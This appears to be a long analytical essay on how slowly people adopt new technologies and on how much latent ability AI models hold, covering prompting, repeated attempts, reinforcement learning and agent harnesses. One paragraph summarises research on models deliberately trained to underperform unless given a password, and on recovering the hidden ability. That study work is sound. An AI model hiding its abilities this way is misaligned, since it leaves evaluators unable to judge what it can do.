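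ATI also announced its plans first, presenting its Stream Computing initiative on 29 September 2006, almost six weeks before CUDA. It reported gains of 16 times for a financial risk simulation and 20 times for a search for oil and gas. But Newton noted that Stream Computing was a direction for the company and not yet a product, and judged that Nvidia's C compiler made its approach more accessible to software companies. Nvidia also showcased a result in which researchers cut the time to build a three-dimensional X-ray image from five hours to five minutes, though the comparison was with "standard workstation hardware", which may have been a weak baseline, as in other claims of the time.

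By 2015 Nvidia had written more than a dozen CUDA libraries, and other organisations had written hundreds. Nvidia also supported OpenACC, a set of annotations that let scientists mark the parallel parts of a program and leave the rest to the compiler. According to The Next Platform, about 8,000 scientists were using OpenACC. Each library made Nvidia's chips more useful to people who had never learned to program them, and a rival had to match the whole collection, however fast its chip was.

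This suggests that a tooling gap can close for one make of chip and stay open for another with similar or better arithmetic. Tools may not explain the whole difference, since Nvidia's chips also had more precise arithmetic in 2005 and new circuits for general computing in 2006. Much of the remaining work for a rival is rewriting and tuning code that already exists for Nvidia's chips, which AI models have begun to do.

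## Adoption times across many technologies

Large American factories waited about twenty years for equipment that made electric drive practical, while programmers waited about six years for CUDA. The table lists the main dates in the three histories.

| | Capability available | First specialist use | Usable tools | Common use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors in US factories | 1883 | 1892 | 1904 (large factories), about 1915 (small ones) | about 1920 |
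| Multicore processors | 2005 | 2005 | about 2011 (regular calculations), after 2018 (much desktop software) | not by 2018 |
| General computing on graphics chips | 2001 | 2002 | 2007 | after 2012, among AI researchers |

The dates in the first column are fairly firm, and so is CUDA's release in 2007. Most of the other dates are judgement calls. Specialist use of electric drive could start in 1883, with the first small factory motors, or in 1892, when General Electric was running a whole works on group drive. The 2001 date for graphics chips applies only to simple arithmetic on long lists.

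The date of common use is the hardest to determine. According to Rinehart's Senate testimony on AI, *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy* (2026), electricity overtook steam in American manufacturing around 1920, but the transition did not end until the 1940s. Either date could go in the last column. The graphics chip date covers one small profession, so it is not really comparable with a date for all factories.

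In each case, specialists were using the technology five to twelve years before the first generally usable tools appeared. This order follows partly from the definitions, since somebody usually has to struggle with a machine before anyone knows what tools it needs.

### What the studies count

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, on average. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, covers 31 technologies in 139 countries, from the spinning machinery of 1779 to 4G mobile networks. The mean lag was 41 years and the median was 36. A tenth of the lags were 7 years or less, and a tenth were 81 years or more.

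"Adoption" in these studies means a technology's arrival in a country, which can come long before most people there use it. The researchers do not observe the arrival itself. They infer it from later figures on use, with a method that Comin and Mestieri, in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), extended to separate late arrival from light use. A simplified version of the equation is

y = a + b × t + c × ln(t − τ − D)

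where y is the logarithm of the amount in use, t is the year, τ is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag. The term a is higher in countries that use the technology heavily, while b and c set the shape of the curve. Take a technology invented in 1900. If it reached a country in 1920, the quantity in brackets doubles from 10 to 20 between 1930 and 1940. If it arrived in 1900, the same quantity grows only from 30 to 40. Fast growth in the 1930s therefore suggests a late arrival, whereas use that is low throughout lowers a and leaves D unchanged.

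This works only when the data are good. Fink and colleagues judged 57% of their estimates plausible and precise enough to keep, and some of those still put a technology's arrival a few years before its invention. A few of the lags also seem to depend on when the records begin, and some of these are probably too long. Electric cars have an average lag of 37 years from a 1973 prototype, with almost no variation between countries, which puts their arrival in 2010, the first year of the data. The median arrival dates for tractors and fertiliser both fall in 1961, although the study dates their inventions 18 years apart.

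*How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?* (Gross, Hanna and colleagues, 2018) followed 13 energy and consumer products from the first laboratory prototype until use reached 20% of its peak, usually in a country that adopted the product early. The median was 32 years overall and 27 years for products bought by end users. It was 43 years for ways of generating electricity, perhaps because power stations last for decades and owners are slow to replace them. According to Axios' *The long road to clean energy innovation* (2020), the International Energy Agency projected that technologies that are still new, such as long-haul electric trucks, would take between 18 and more than 100 years to get from a first prototype to 1% of the market in the first country to adopt them.

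| Source | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comin and Hobijn | invention | estimated arrival in a country | mean 45 years |
| Fink and colleagues | invention, or commercial launch for mobile networks | estimated arrival in a country | mean 41 years, median 36 |
| Gross and colleagues | laboratory prototype | 20% of peak use | median 32 years, range 20 to 69 |
| International Energy Agency, in Axios | prototype | 1% of the first market | projected 18 to over 100 years |

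The averages look similar, but largely by coincidence, because the studies measure different things. Both count from 1885 for cars, but Fink and colleagues find an average of 39 years until cars arrived in a country, while Gross and colleagues find 69 years until Americans owned a fifth as many cars as they eventually would. The starting dates can also differ. For wind power, Gross and colleagues count from 1957, and Fink and colleagues count from 1978, the year of the first reliable multi-megawatt turbine. For solar power, the count could start in 1954, with the silicon cell, or in the 1870s, when scientists established that light could produce a current in selenium.

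These figures include years when the technology itself was still improving, so none of them is strictly a tooling gap or a diffusion lag. A solar cell in 1954, for example, not only had few users but was also less capable and more expensive than a modern panel.

Some of the variation in adoption times comes from missing tools. Rinehart cites work by the economist Daniel Gross on American tractors. Farmers in the wheat-growing states of Kansas and the Dakotas first adopted tractors in the 1920s, but tractors took another two decades to become common in the Corn Belt. Manufacturers had first designed them for a narrow range of jobs that suited existing equipment, and only later made them general enough for other farms.

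### The trend towards shorter lags

Newer technologies have generally spread faster. Fink and colleagues estimate that the typical lag falls by 1.1% for each year later a technology was invented, or by two-thirds over a century. In rich countries it falls by 0.7% a year, or by half over a century. These trends are a poor basis for forecasts. Extending them to a technology invented in 2020 gives a lag of about ten years in rich countries and about eight in developing ones, which would mean poorer countries get new technologies first.

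The speed-up looks much larger after 1990, at 5.7% a year, but that figure comes from only three technologies (2G, 3G and 4G mobile networks). Their lags are measured from commercial launch, after the laboratory work was finished, whereas solar power's lag is measured from the laboratory stage. The data also count people who live within reach of a network, whether or not they use it. So the average of two years for 4G reflects how fast companies can put up equipment for an improved version of a service people already have. The abstract gives an average lag of 15 years for technologies invented since 2000, which does not match the paper's estimates of seven years for 3G and two for 4G.

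Separate evidence supports the long-run trend. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that countries' levels of use converged three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for earlier ones. This measure compares countries with one another, so it does not depend on choosing an invention date.

Lags also vary more between technologies than between countries. In Fink and colleagues' data, the technology alone accounts for 58% of the variation in lags, compared with 28% for the country alone. An average over ships, fertiliser and the internet is therefore a weak guide to any new technology, unless we know which of them it resembles.

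### Gaps that never closed

All of these samples leave out failures. Gross and colleagues chose commercially successful products, partly because the data were better. Fink and colleagues, following Comin and Mestieri, chose major technologies that both rich and poor countries had widely adopted. Suppose half of new technologies become common after 30 years and the other half never do. A study of the successes would correctly report an average of 30 years, but a new technology would have only an even chance of ever becoming common.

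Intel and Hewlett-Packard's Itanium processor is a well-known failure. It went on sale in 2001 and could carry out several instructions at once, but it relied on the compiler to decide in advance which ones. Compilers managed this for regular numerical work, but they never found enough instructions that could run together in ordinary programs, partly because they could not predict how long data would take to arrive from memory. Rival chips made these decisions while the program was running. Intel shipped the last Itaniums in 2021.

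The Cell processor, from Sony, Toshiba and IBM, had one ordinary core and eight small, fast ones. Each small core worked from its own 256 kilobytes of memory, and programmers had to write the instructions that moved data in and out. Cell reached millions of homes in 2006 inside Sony's PlayStation 3, but many game developers found it hard to use well. Specialists got much more out of it, and in 2008 Roadrunner, an American supercomputer built with a version of Cell, became the first to sustain a quadrillion calculations a second. But Sony chose a conventional processor for its next console in 2013, which left little reason to finish the tools for programming Cell.

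Cell's tooling gap ended because the chip lost its market. Itanium is harder to classify because it may never have had the capability that its peak speed implied. If ordinary programs contained too few independent instructions that a compiler could identify in advance, no tool could have made them run near that speed.

The choice of cases to study can also make gaps look longer than they usually are. Historians write about electrification because its delay was long and puzzling. When usable tools arrive with the machine, as CUDA's compiler did with the new circuits of 2006, there is little delay to explain. It is unclear which of the two biases is larger.

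### Rapid catch-up after a pause

If capability can build up unused, progress might come in a burst once an obstacle disappears. Heninger (2023), in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, looked for such bursts because of a worry about pausing AI development. The worry is that computer chips would keep improving during a pause, so developers could train much larger models as soon as it ended, and AI might jump back to its earlier trend.

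Heninger went through several hundred graphs, from a database of 135 technologies and 21 case studies of possible sudden progress. To fit the pattern, a technology had to show a clear trend, then a pause with an outside cause such as war or regulation, and then rapid growth driven by better inputs.

The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War and did not properly resume until 1963, when a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time. Engineers had developed jet engines for military aircraft in the meantime, but private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958. Record speeds then rose very fast for two years before stalling again, slightly below the old trend. Few people were trying to break the record, and Heninger suggests that somebody would have fitted a jet engine sooner if the record had mattered more.

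Optical cables fit the shape of the graph even better, but their pause came from the technology itself. Moving from the third generation of cable to the fourth required three changes that worked only together, whereas most earlier steps needed one. The pause resembles the problem of missing complements, but it does not count as a hardware overhang.

Heninger concluded that progress after a pause in AI would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate than at a faster one. Governments seldom lift bans completely, and investors and skilled people move elsewhere while a ban lasts. A ban on AI would also reduce demand for AI chips, so the chips might improve more slowly.

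These reasons have little to do with missing tools. Someone writing a better harness for an existing AI model doesn't have to wait for a government to lift a ban, and the money and people are still there. Heninger also searched mainly for changes in cost, production and best recorded performance. If a machine is underused until ordinary people can operate it, those measures may show nothing unusual. The search is fairly good evidence that sudden catch-up in a technology's own progress is rare, but only partial evidence about how fast people adopt abilities that already exist.

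One case in Gross and colleagues' sample is closer to the second question. Efficient gas-fired power stations, which use the waste heat from a gas turbine to drive a steam turbine, date from 1949. In Britain they reached widespread use only five years after the end of a 15-year moratorium on gas-fired generation. The technology already worked and power companies wanted it, so adoption was fast once the rules allowed it.

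### The argument from this record to AI

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* and a later guide to it, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue that AI will also take decades to transform the economy. They divide the process into four stages: researchers improve the models, companies turn them into products, people learn to use the products, and finally organisations and laws change to suit them. Each stage has its own limit on speed, so improving the models faster does little to shorten the later stages. Narayanan told O'Reilly in an interview that the speed of adoption "depends on the rate at which human behavior can change".

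Their example of a slow institution is air traffic control, which still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century despite the enormous costs. Safety also slows adoption, and hospitals have good reason to be careful. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a review of the original essay, quotes the essay's account of a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that did well in the developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. According to Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026), the trading firm Citadel Securities has extended the argument to AI that improves itself, saying that people and institutions would still adopt it slowly.

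People who expect a slow transition also point to the steam engine. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, but steamships and locomotives appeared about a century later, and many farmers were still ploughing with horses a century after that. This is good evidence that large transitions take a long time, but weaker evidence that people are slow to use the technology they have. Much of the delay was the time engineers needed to build a better engine, because the early ones wasted fuel, were far too heavy for a vehicle and could not turn a wheel smoothly.

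AI reaches its users over networks and devices they already have, so a developer can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people on the day it is ready. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this "probably made diffusion slightly faster", but they distinguish having access to a capability from using it. They report that almost a year after OpenAI added reasoning models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users were using them on any given day, and that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. At least some of the delay therefore came from a missing tool, which OpenAI supplied with one change to the product.

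The historical averages also include the time it took to build railways, power stations and ships. More than half of Fink and colleagues' observations concern technologies invented before 1900. Lags are much shorter for technologies that needed less new construction, averaging 14 years for personal computers and 6 for the internet. Surgery may be a better comparison for work that depends on skill and trust. Kidney transplants took an average of 14 years to arrive in a country, liver transplants 19 and heart surgery 13, though each figure covers only 16 to 24 countries. Leaving out technologies that needed heavy construction shortens the typical lag from about 40 years to roughly 5 to 20, which is still far longer than the months between new AI models.

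Even those lags may not apply if AI can fit itself into existing jobs. Second Thoughts raises this possibility, noting that firms had to restructure jobs around earlier technologies. A company that can hand a whole task to an AI system, as it would to a contractor, may have few staff to retrain. AI models can also write some of the tools they need. Second Thoughts adds that start-ups or lightly regulated countries might adopt AI early and out-compete everyone else. New cotton mills used electricity to out-compete old ones to some extent, but took years to displace them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety concerns to restrain early adopters too, though they concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself.

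The record is least informative about the earliest users. An adoption lag of 14 years is a figure for a whole country, and even the shortest lags in these studies, from countries that moved early, don't show how soon the most skilled people there succeeded. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the risks of AI, like its benefits, arise when people deploy it, which gives society time to respond. This is convincing for a faulty diagnostic tool, whose harm grows with the number of hospitals that rely on it, but much less so for a cyberattack, which needs only one capable group. In the three detailed histories, specialists began using the new capability within nine years, and in computing within about one.

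## Experiments on how much unused ability AI models hold

Adoption statistics show how long people took to use a technology, but not how much of its capability they missed in the meantime. With AI models, researchers can measure the missed capability directly by giving the same model the same test twice, changing only how they use it, and comparing the scores. The difference is a minimum estimate of the ability the old method left unused.

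### Step-by-step prompting

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) ran an influential early experiment of this kind in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, using GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. The solved examples in a prompt usually gave only the answer to each problem, but Wei and colleagues wrote eight that also showed the working. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved.

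| Model (parameters) | Examples with answers only | Examples with working |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM (8 billion) | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM (62 billion) | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM (540 billion) | 17.9 | 56.9 |
| GPT-3 (175 billion) | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| LaMDA (137 billion) | 6.5 | 14.3 |

The largest version of Google's PaLM model tripled its score, while the smallest version's score fell slightly. Wei and colleagues found that small models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning. This suggests that the examples drew out an ability that only the large models had.

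They also used LaMDA, another Google model, to test why the method worked. The model scored 6.4% when it wrote a row of dots in place of the working, so extra computation alone did not help. It scored 6.1% when it gave the answer before the working, so the examples were not simply reminding it of relevant knowledge, and the model had to write the steps first for the method to help.

The result could also depend on who wrote the prompt. In a task about whether a coin ended up heads or tails, the model scored 99.6% with one author's examples and 71.4% with another's. In a different task, reversing a list of five items, two authors failed to write examples that worked, but the model solved the task perfectly with a third author's examples. Without the third author, the team could easily have concluded that the model couldn't reverse a list.

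### Gains measured in training compute

A ten-point gain on a maths test is hard to compare with a ten-point gain on a general knowledge test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted such gains into a common unit, the *compute-equivalent gain*:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Here C is the compute used to train the model, and C′ is the training compute needed to reach the improved score without the new method. Suppose a better prompt raises a model's score on a test from 40% to 55%. If reaching 55% with the old prompt would take five times as much training compute, the better prompt has a compute-equivalent gain of 5.

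Davidson and colleagues mostly looked for published cases in which a model with an enhancement beat a larger model without one, and ran no experiments of their own. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters and access to a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on several tests. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the tools improved results on those tests by as much as a more than 20-fold increase in training compute would have.

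| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training (share of original) | Cost per use (multiple) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator, search and other tools | over 20 on some tests | about 0.1% | 1 |
| Step-by-step prompting | over 9 on many tests | none | 10 |
| Agent with memory and sub-tasks | over 10 on a coding test | none | about 80 |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | over 26 on a maths test | about 0.05% | 200 |
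| Training on human instructions and preferences | over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | about 0.3% | 1 |

Most of the methods improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and any extra training they needed typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Far more people can therefore improve a model than can afford to train one. Partly for this reason, Davidson and colleagues suggested that developers include a safety margin when they test models for dangerous abilities.

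The figures are less comparable than they look. If a test score barely rises with more training compute, matching even a small improvement from prompting would take an enormous amount of compute. Wei and colleagues thought step-by-step prompting helped most on such tests. The gains are also specific to particular tasks, and they cannot simply be multiplied together, because two methods may fix the same weakness. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single estimate but more in the overall pattern.

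Since 2023, developers have trained models to use several of these methods themselves, such as writing long chains of reasoning and using tools, so adding "think step by step" to a prompt is unlikely to help as much as it once did. The estimates are good evidence that people left a lot of ability unused in the models of the early 2020s, but a poor guide to how much they leave unused in current ones.

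### Repeated attempts

A simpler method is to let the model try again. The score *pass@k* is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. If every try has the same chance of success p, and the tries are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem on 2% of tries has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of solving it at least once in 100 tries. This calculation holds only if the 2% applies to each problem. A model that always solves two problems in a hundred and never solves the rest also averages 2%, but 100 tries don't improve its score. Researchers therefore have to measure pass@k rather than calculate it from an average success rate.

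*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested a DeepSeek model on repairing real faults in open-source software. The model fixed 15.9% of them with one try each and 56% with 250 tries each. The best system at the time fixed 43% in a single try. With the same harness, five tries from the DeepSeek model fixed more faults than one try from OpenAI's GPT-4o (29.6% compared with 24%) and cost less ($10.80 in total compared with $39).

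Some of the other gains are more doubtful. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, solved 0.27% of maths problems with one try at each and 57% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues counted any try with the right final answer, so some of these successes were probably lucky guesses. On programming problems, where a guess rarely passes the tests, no Pythia model solved anything even with as many tries. Brown and colleagues suspect that these models had also seen too little code in training.

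A model that succeeds on 2% of tries produces about 98 wrong answers for every two right ones, so the user needs a way to find the right ones. Programmers can run tests, and mathematicians can use a proof checker. Without such a checker, extra tries soon stop helping. Brown and colleagues gave maths problems to a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, which produced at least one right answer for 82.9% of the problems in 100 tries and for 98.4% in 10,000. But when they picked one answer per problem, either by majority vote or with a second model that scored the answers, the share of problems answered correctly rose at most from 40.5% to 41.4% over the same range.

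Attackers can often tell whether an attempt worked, because a break-in either succeeds or fails. But the target may notice thousands of attempts, unless the attackers can practise on their own copy of the software.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Reinforcement learning is now one of the main ways to train models to reason. In the usual version, the model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like the correct ones. This raises scores considerably, but researchers disagree about whether it gives a model new abilities or makes it do reliably what it could already do occasionally.

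*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on maths, programming and problems with pictures. The maths tests mainly used Qwen models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. The trained models did better with one try at each problem, but the original models caught up and then overtook them as the number of tries rose into the tens or hundreds. On one set of maths problems, the original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more than its trained version when each had 128 tries per problem.

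Training can raise a model's success rate on a single try while reducing the number of problems it can solve in many tries. In an invented example, a model solves problem A on 10% of tries and problem B on 2% before training. After training, it solves A on 90% of tries and never solves B. Its average success rate on a single try rises from 6% to 45%. But given 256 tries at each problem, it would almost certainly have solved both before training, and afterward it solves only A.

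The original models might have come out ahead by guessing, so Yue and colleagues read the models' reasoning on some of the hardest problems. They checked 25 problems from GSM8K, and found that the original model had at least one sound solution to 24 of them and the trained model to 23. The samples are small, but the pattern was the same in programming, where guessing is much harder.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) disputes the measure. It counts a try as a success only when both the working and the final answer are correct, and by that measure the trained models did better at every number of tries up to 1,024. Others dispute how general the finding is. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, a project called ProRL reported that after much longer training, new problems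 became solvable in some difficult coding and unfamiliar tasks, but there was no further progress in others.

The best evidence that reinforcement learning can create new abilities comes from an artificial task. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) describes a small model trained from scratch on rules for replacing strings of letters. One rule might shorten "ae" to "c" and another "bc" to "a", so that "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". The length of each answer was limited, so the model could solve harder problems only by combining steps, such as going straight from "bae" to "a". Before reinforcement learning, it solved none of the 32 hardest problems in 1,024 tries. Afterwards, it could solve problems of this difficulty within 16 tries.

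They found something similar when Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model with 4 billion parameters, had to simplify logic circuits. After reinforcement learning, it solved 57 of 160 problems that were too long to solve one step at a time, with at most 16 tries at each. Before this training, the model had rarely solved any of them in 1,024 tries. The trained model also used a kind of shortcut that it had never been shown or needed in training, and applied it correctly on seven of nine circuits.

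These shortcuts look new, but the length limit made the problems hard. The starting model solved 39 of the 40 circuits that were short enough, so with a higher limit it might have solved many of the longer ones too.

This possibility matters because length limits account for much of the gain in ordinary models too. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 publicly released models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, to the models they were trained from. With limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens (short pieces of text), 82% of the change in score came from whether the model finished its answer within the limit. Yang then selected problems on which the trained models had done better under the 4,000-token limit. The original models' score on these problems rose from 44% to 80% when they could write 64,000 tokens, above the trained models' 68%.

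When the original models had enough room, most of the remaining gain came from being right more often on problems they could already solve. Newly solved problems, which Yang defined as those the original model had failed eight times out of eight, added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of Yang's four test sets. That definition is generous, which makes the small figure more convincing. Of the 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, just 3.5% held up on a closer check.

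A much smaller test had a similar result. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 within 64 tries, but longer training also brought a modest real improvement in reasoning.

So far, reinforcement learning on maths and science problems seems mostly to have made small and medium-sized models more reliable. Yang's models had already learned to reason before this training, so they had less to gain from it. Neither Yang nor Yue and colleagues tested the largest commercial models, whose developers use far more reinforcement learning, including on long tasks with tools.

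### Where elicitation ends and creation begins

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose that training *elicits* a capability if it makes the model more likely to do something it could already do within a realistic number of tries, and *creates* one if it enables the model to do something it previously could not do within that many tries. The limit on tries matters because a language model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability, so "possible in principle" would be too weak a test.

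A common form of reinforcement learning rewards good answers but penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. In theory, the best result gives each answer y a probability proportional to

p(y) × e^(R(y)/β)

where p is its original probability, R is its reward, and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose correct answers earn a reward of 1, wrong ones earn 0, and β is 0.1. Each correct answer then gains a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, relative to a wrong one. A model that was right once in 1,000 tries becomes right about 96% of the time. This looks like a new ability, but training has only changed the odds. If the model was originally right once in a trillion tries, the same calculation leaves it right about once in 45 million. In practice it would not improve at all, since it would never produce a correct answer to learn from.

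Whether an ability counts as elicited or created therefore depends on how many tries someone can make. A person typing into a chatbot cannot practically use an ability that appears once in 100,000 tries, but a laboratory with an automatic checker can. The number of tries a model needs before training also gives some indication of what training could soon make routine.

### Predictions from component skills

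A model may be able to do every step of a task and still fail to combine them. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning can fix this in three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. Qu taught them two operations on five-digit numbers: moving the first digit to the end, and adding three to the first digit. Each test problem required two to four operations in a row, including at least one of each kind. Some versions of the models were also given 100 or 300 examples of mixed sequences before reinforcement learning began. The table shows the percentage of single tries that succeeded before and after reinforcement learning.

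| Mixed examples seen | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 0 |
| 100 | 6.4 → 45.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 4.6 → 31.1 |
| 300 | 75.1 → 98.8 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 19.2 → 86.8 |

Without mixed examples, all three models could do each operation almost perfectly but solved no test problem in 64 tries. Two of them then learned nothing from reinforcement learning. Gemma did learn. Qu later found that before reinforcement learning, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 tries, which was apparently enough to start the learning.

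Other experiments found that models often fail to combine skills they have learned separately. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning improved separate maths skills, but models mostly failed at problems that needed two of them together. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that models could learn to solve chains of three to five problems if they had already seen chains of two, but made no progress if they hadn't. On the other hand, *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that a 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 36.9% on unfamiliar combinations after learning the separate skills and then training with reinforcement learning, compared with 10.5% after learning to copy worked combinations.

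Qu's results suggest that reinforcement learning is likely to work if the model occasionally solves the whole task during training. Qu does not claim that testing the separate skills improves this prediction, and one result shows that such tests can mislead. Models that learned the second operation only from mixed examples used it correctly in some complete solutions, but scored close to zero when Qu tested it alone. A safety tester who checked only the separate steps of a dangerous task could miss an ability in the same way.

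### Little data, no labels and hidden abilities

If a model already has an ability, a small amount of training should bring it out. According to Yang's review of earlier work, a 2025 experiment by Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on a single problem produced most of the gain that training on a full set did. Other researchers got much of the gain with rewards unrelated to whether the answer was right. A model can hardly learn mathematics from one problem, so these results strongly suggest that the models already had the ability. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) also found that models could perform individual complex reasoning steps before any such training.

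Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, train a model without using known correct answers. The model labels a set of statements, for example as true or false. The method starts with about eight random labels, then adds and revises labels one at a time, searching for a set in which the model can predict each label from all the others and no two labels contradict each other. The researchers then train the model on these labels.

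On maths solutions and common misconceptions, this method worked as well as training on the correct labels. It also reached about 80% accuracy at judging which of two blog posts a man had written, compared with 60% for human judges. An assistant trained on these labels from a version of Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet was about as good on average as one trained with human labels, though weaker at maths and coding.

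The method fails when the model has no reason to find the intended idea. Wen and colleagues made up a preference for poems that mention the sun, but asked the model only which poem was better, and it did no better than chance at picking the preferred poems. Researchers can elicit an ability without knowing the right answers, but they still have to point the model towards the right task.

A stricter test is to hide an ability on purpose and see whether elicitation recovers it. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. Training on a few good demonstrations often restored the full ability without the password. Reinforcement learning often worked too when the researchers had no demonstrations but could score answers. These results are encouraging for safety testers, but the researchers knew what they had hidden,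 and testers of a new model may not know what to look for. Poor performance caused by a short course of training, as in this experiment, may also be easier to undo than poor performance with other causes.

### How much harness a strong agent needs

Besides changing how a model answers through prompts and extra training, developers can change what it can do with its answers by changing its harness. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) compared harnesses on MLE-bench, a set of past competitions in which people built machine-learning systems. It kept the model, hardware and time limit the same and added one layer of harness at a time.

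The first layer made by far the largest difference. In the simplest set-up, the model wrote a complete program in a chat, and the harness ran it and sent back any error messages. In the next set-up, the model could open files, run commands and correct its own work. This greatly improved the results of strong open-weight models such as GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, and also helped a weaker one, Gemma 4.

Adding further layers made little difference. Brilliantov and colleagues tried four ways of choosing which earlier attempt the model should build on. The largest difference between any two was 2.7 percentile points in the competition rankings, too small to distinguish from chance. They then compared GLM 5.2 working alone for 24 hours, in one continuous session with a few simple tools, with set-ups that used several agents.

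| Set-up with GLM 5.2 | Competitions with a medal-winning result |
|---|---|
| One continuous session | 55.7% |
| + helpers to which it could delegate work | 45.2% |
| + three sessions at once | 52.4% |
| + three sessions that could send each other messages | 33.3% |

They also tested four published harnesses designed for this kind of work. With GLM 5.2 on a larger set of competitions, the single session won medals in 62.5% of them, and the best of the four harnesses in 47.1%. None of the four was significantly better than the single session with any of the strong models. The single session used more computing per run than some of the harnesses, at an estimated $12.12 compared with $1.95 for one of them, not counting the rented hardware.

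The smaller Gemma 4 31B did better on average with one elaborate harness than with the single session. Brilliantov and colleagues conclude that weaker models still benefit from such harnesses. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from one model, and the margins of error for the medal rates overlap. There is better evidence that strong models gain little, although the study could have missed small gains.

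Their explanation is that models now learn in training to do what the harness used to do for them. Older models could not run their own code or react to an error, so engineers wrote harnesses that planned the work, stored earlier attempts and chose what to try next. Developers have since trained models to do these things themselves. Records of the long sessions support this explanation. Without instructions from a harness, the models tried unusual techniques, reused their earlier code and, towards the end, concentrated on refining their results. Step-by-step reasoning also began as a prompting technique and is now a normal part of training.

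If the explanation is right, the gap that outside engineers can close by writing a better harness should shrink with each new model, because more of the ability would be available at release. This applies at least to work that developers train their models to do. Larger gaps could remain in fields where developers do little training or avoid it because the ability is dangerous. Older open-weight models would also keep their gaps until somebody trained them further.

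Somebody may still find a better harness, even for strong models. The most useful layer in this study was one of the simplest, and researchers who compared only chat-based harnesses would have missed it.

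## How long AI models have waited for their tools

At least four times since 2020, people found a much better way to use a kind of language model that was already available. The table lists the dates for each case, and the last date for each is when someone with no special skill could get the benefit.

| Ability | Model available | First known skilled use | Widely usable tool | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
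| Step-by-step reasoning | June 2020 (GPT-3) | July 2020 | May 2022 ("Let's think step by step") | 23 months |
| Conversation | June 2020 (GPT-3) or early 2022 (GPT-3.5) | July 2020 | November 2022 (ChatGPT) | 29 months or about 10 |
| Programming as an agent | June 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | September 2024 | February 2025 (Claude Code) | 8 months |
| Always-on assistance | November 2025 (Claude Opus 4.5) | December 2025 | February 2026 (scheduled tasks in Anthropic's Cowork) | 3 months |

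Developers kept improving the models while people were building these tools, so it is easier to say how long each gap lasted than how much of the later improvement came from the tool.

### Step-by-step prompting

OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper in May 2020 and let the first outside users try the model in June. In *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, Matuschak counts 19 months from the GPT-3 paper to the one in which Wei and colleagues tested step-by-step examples. Matuschak suggests that developers may therefore be unable to test a model's abilities reliably before releasing it.

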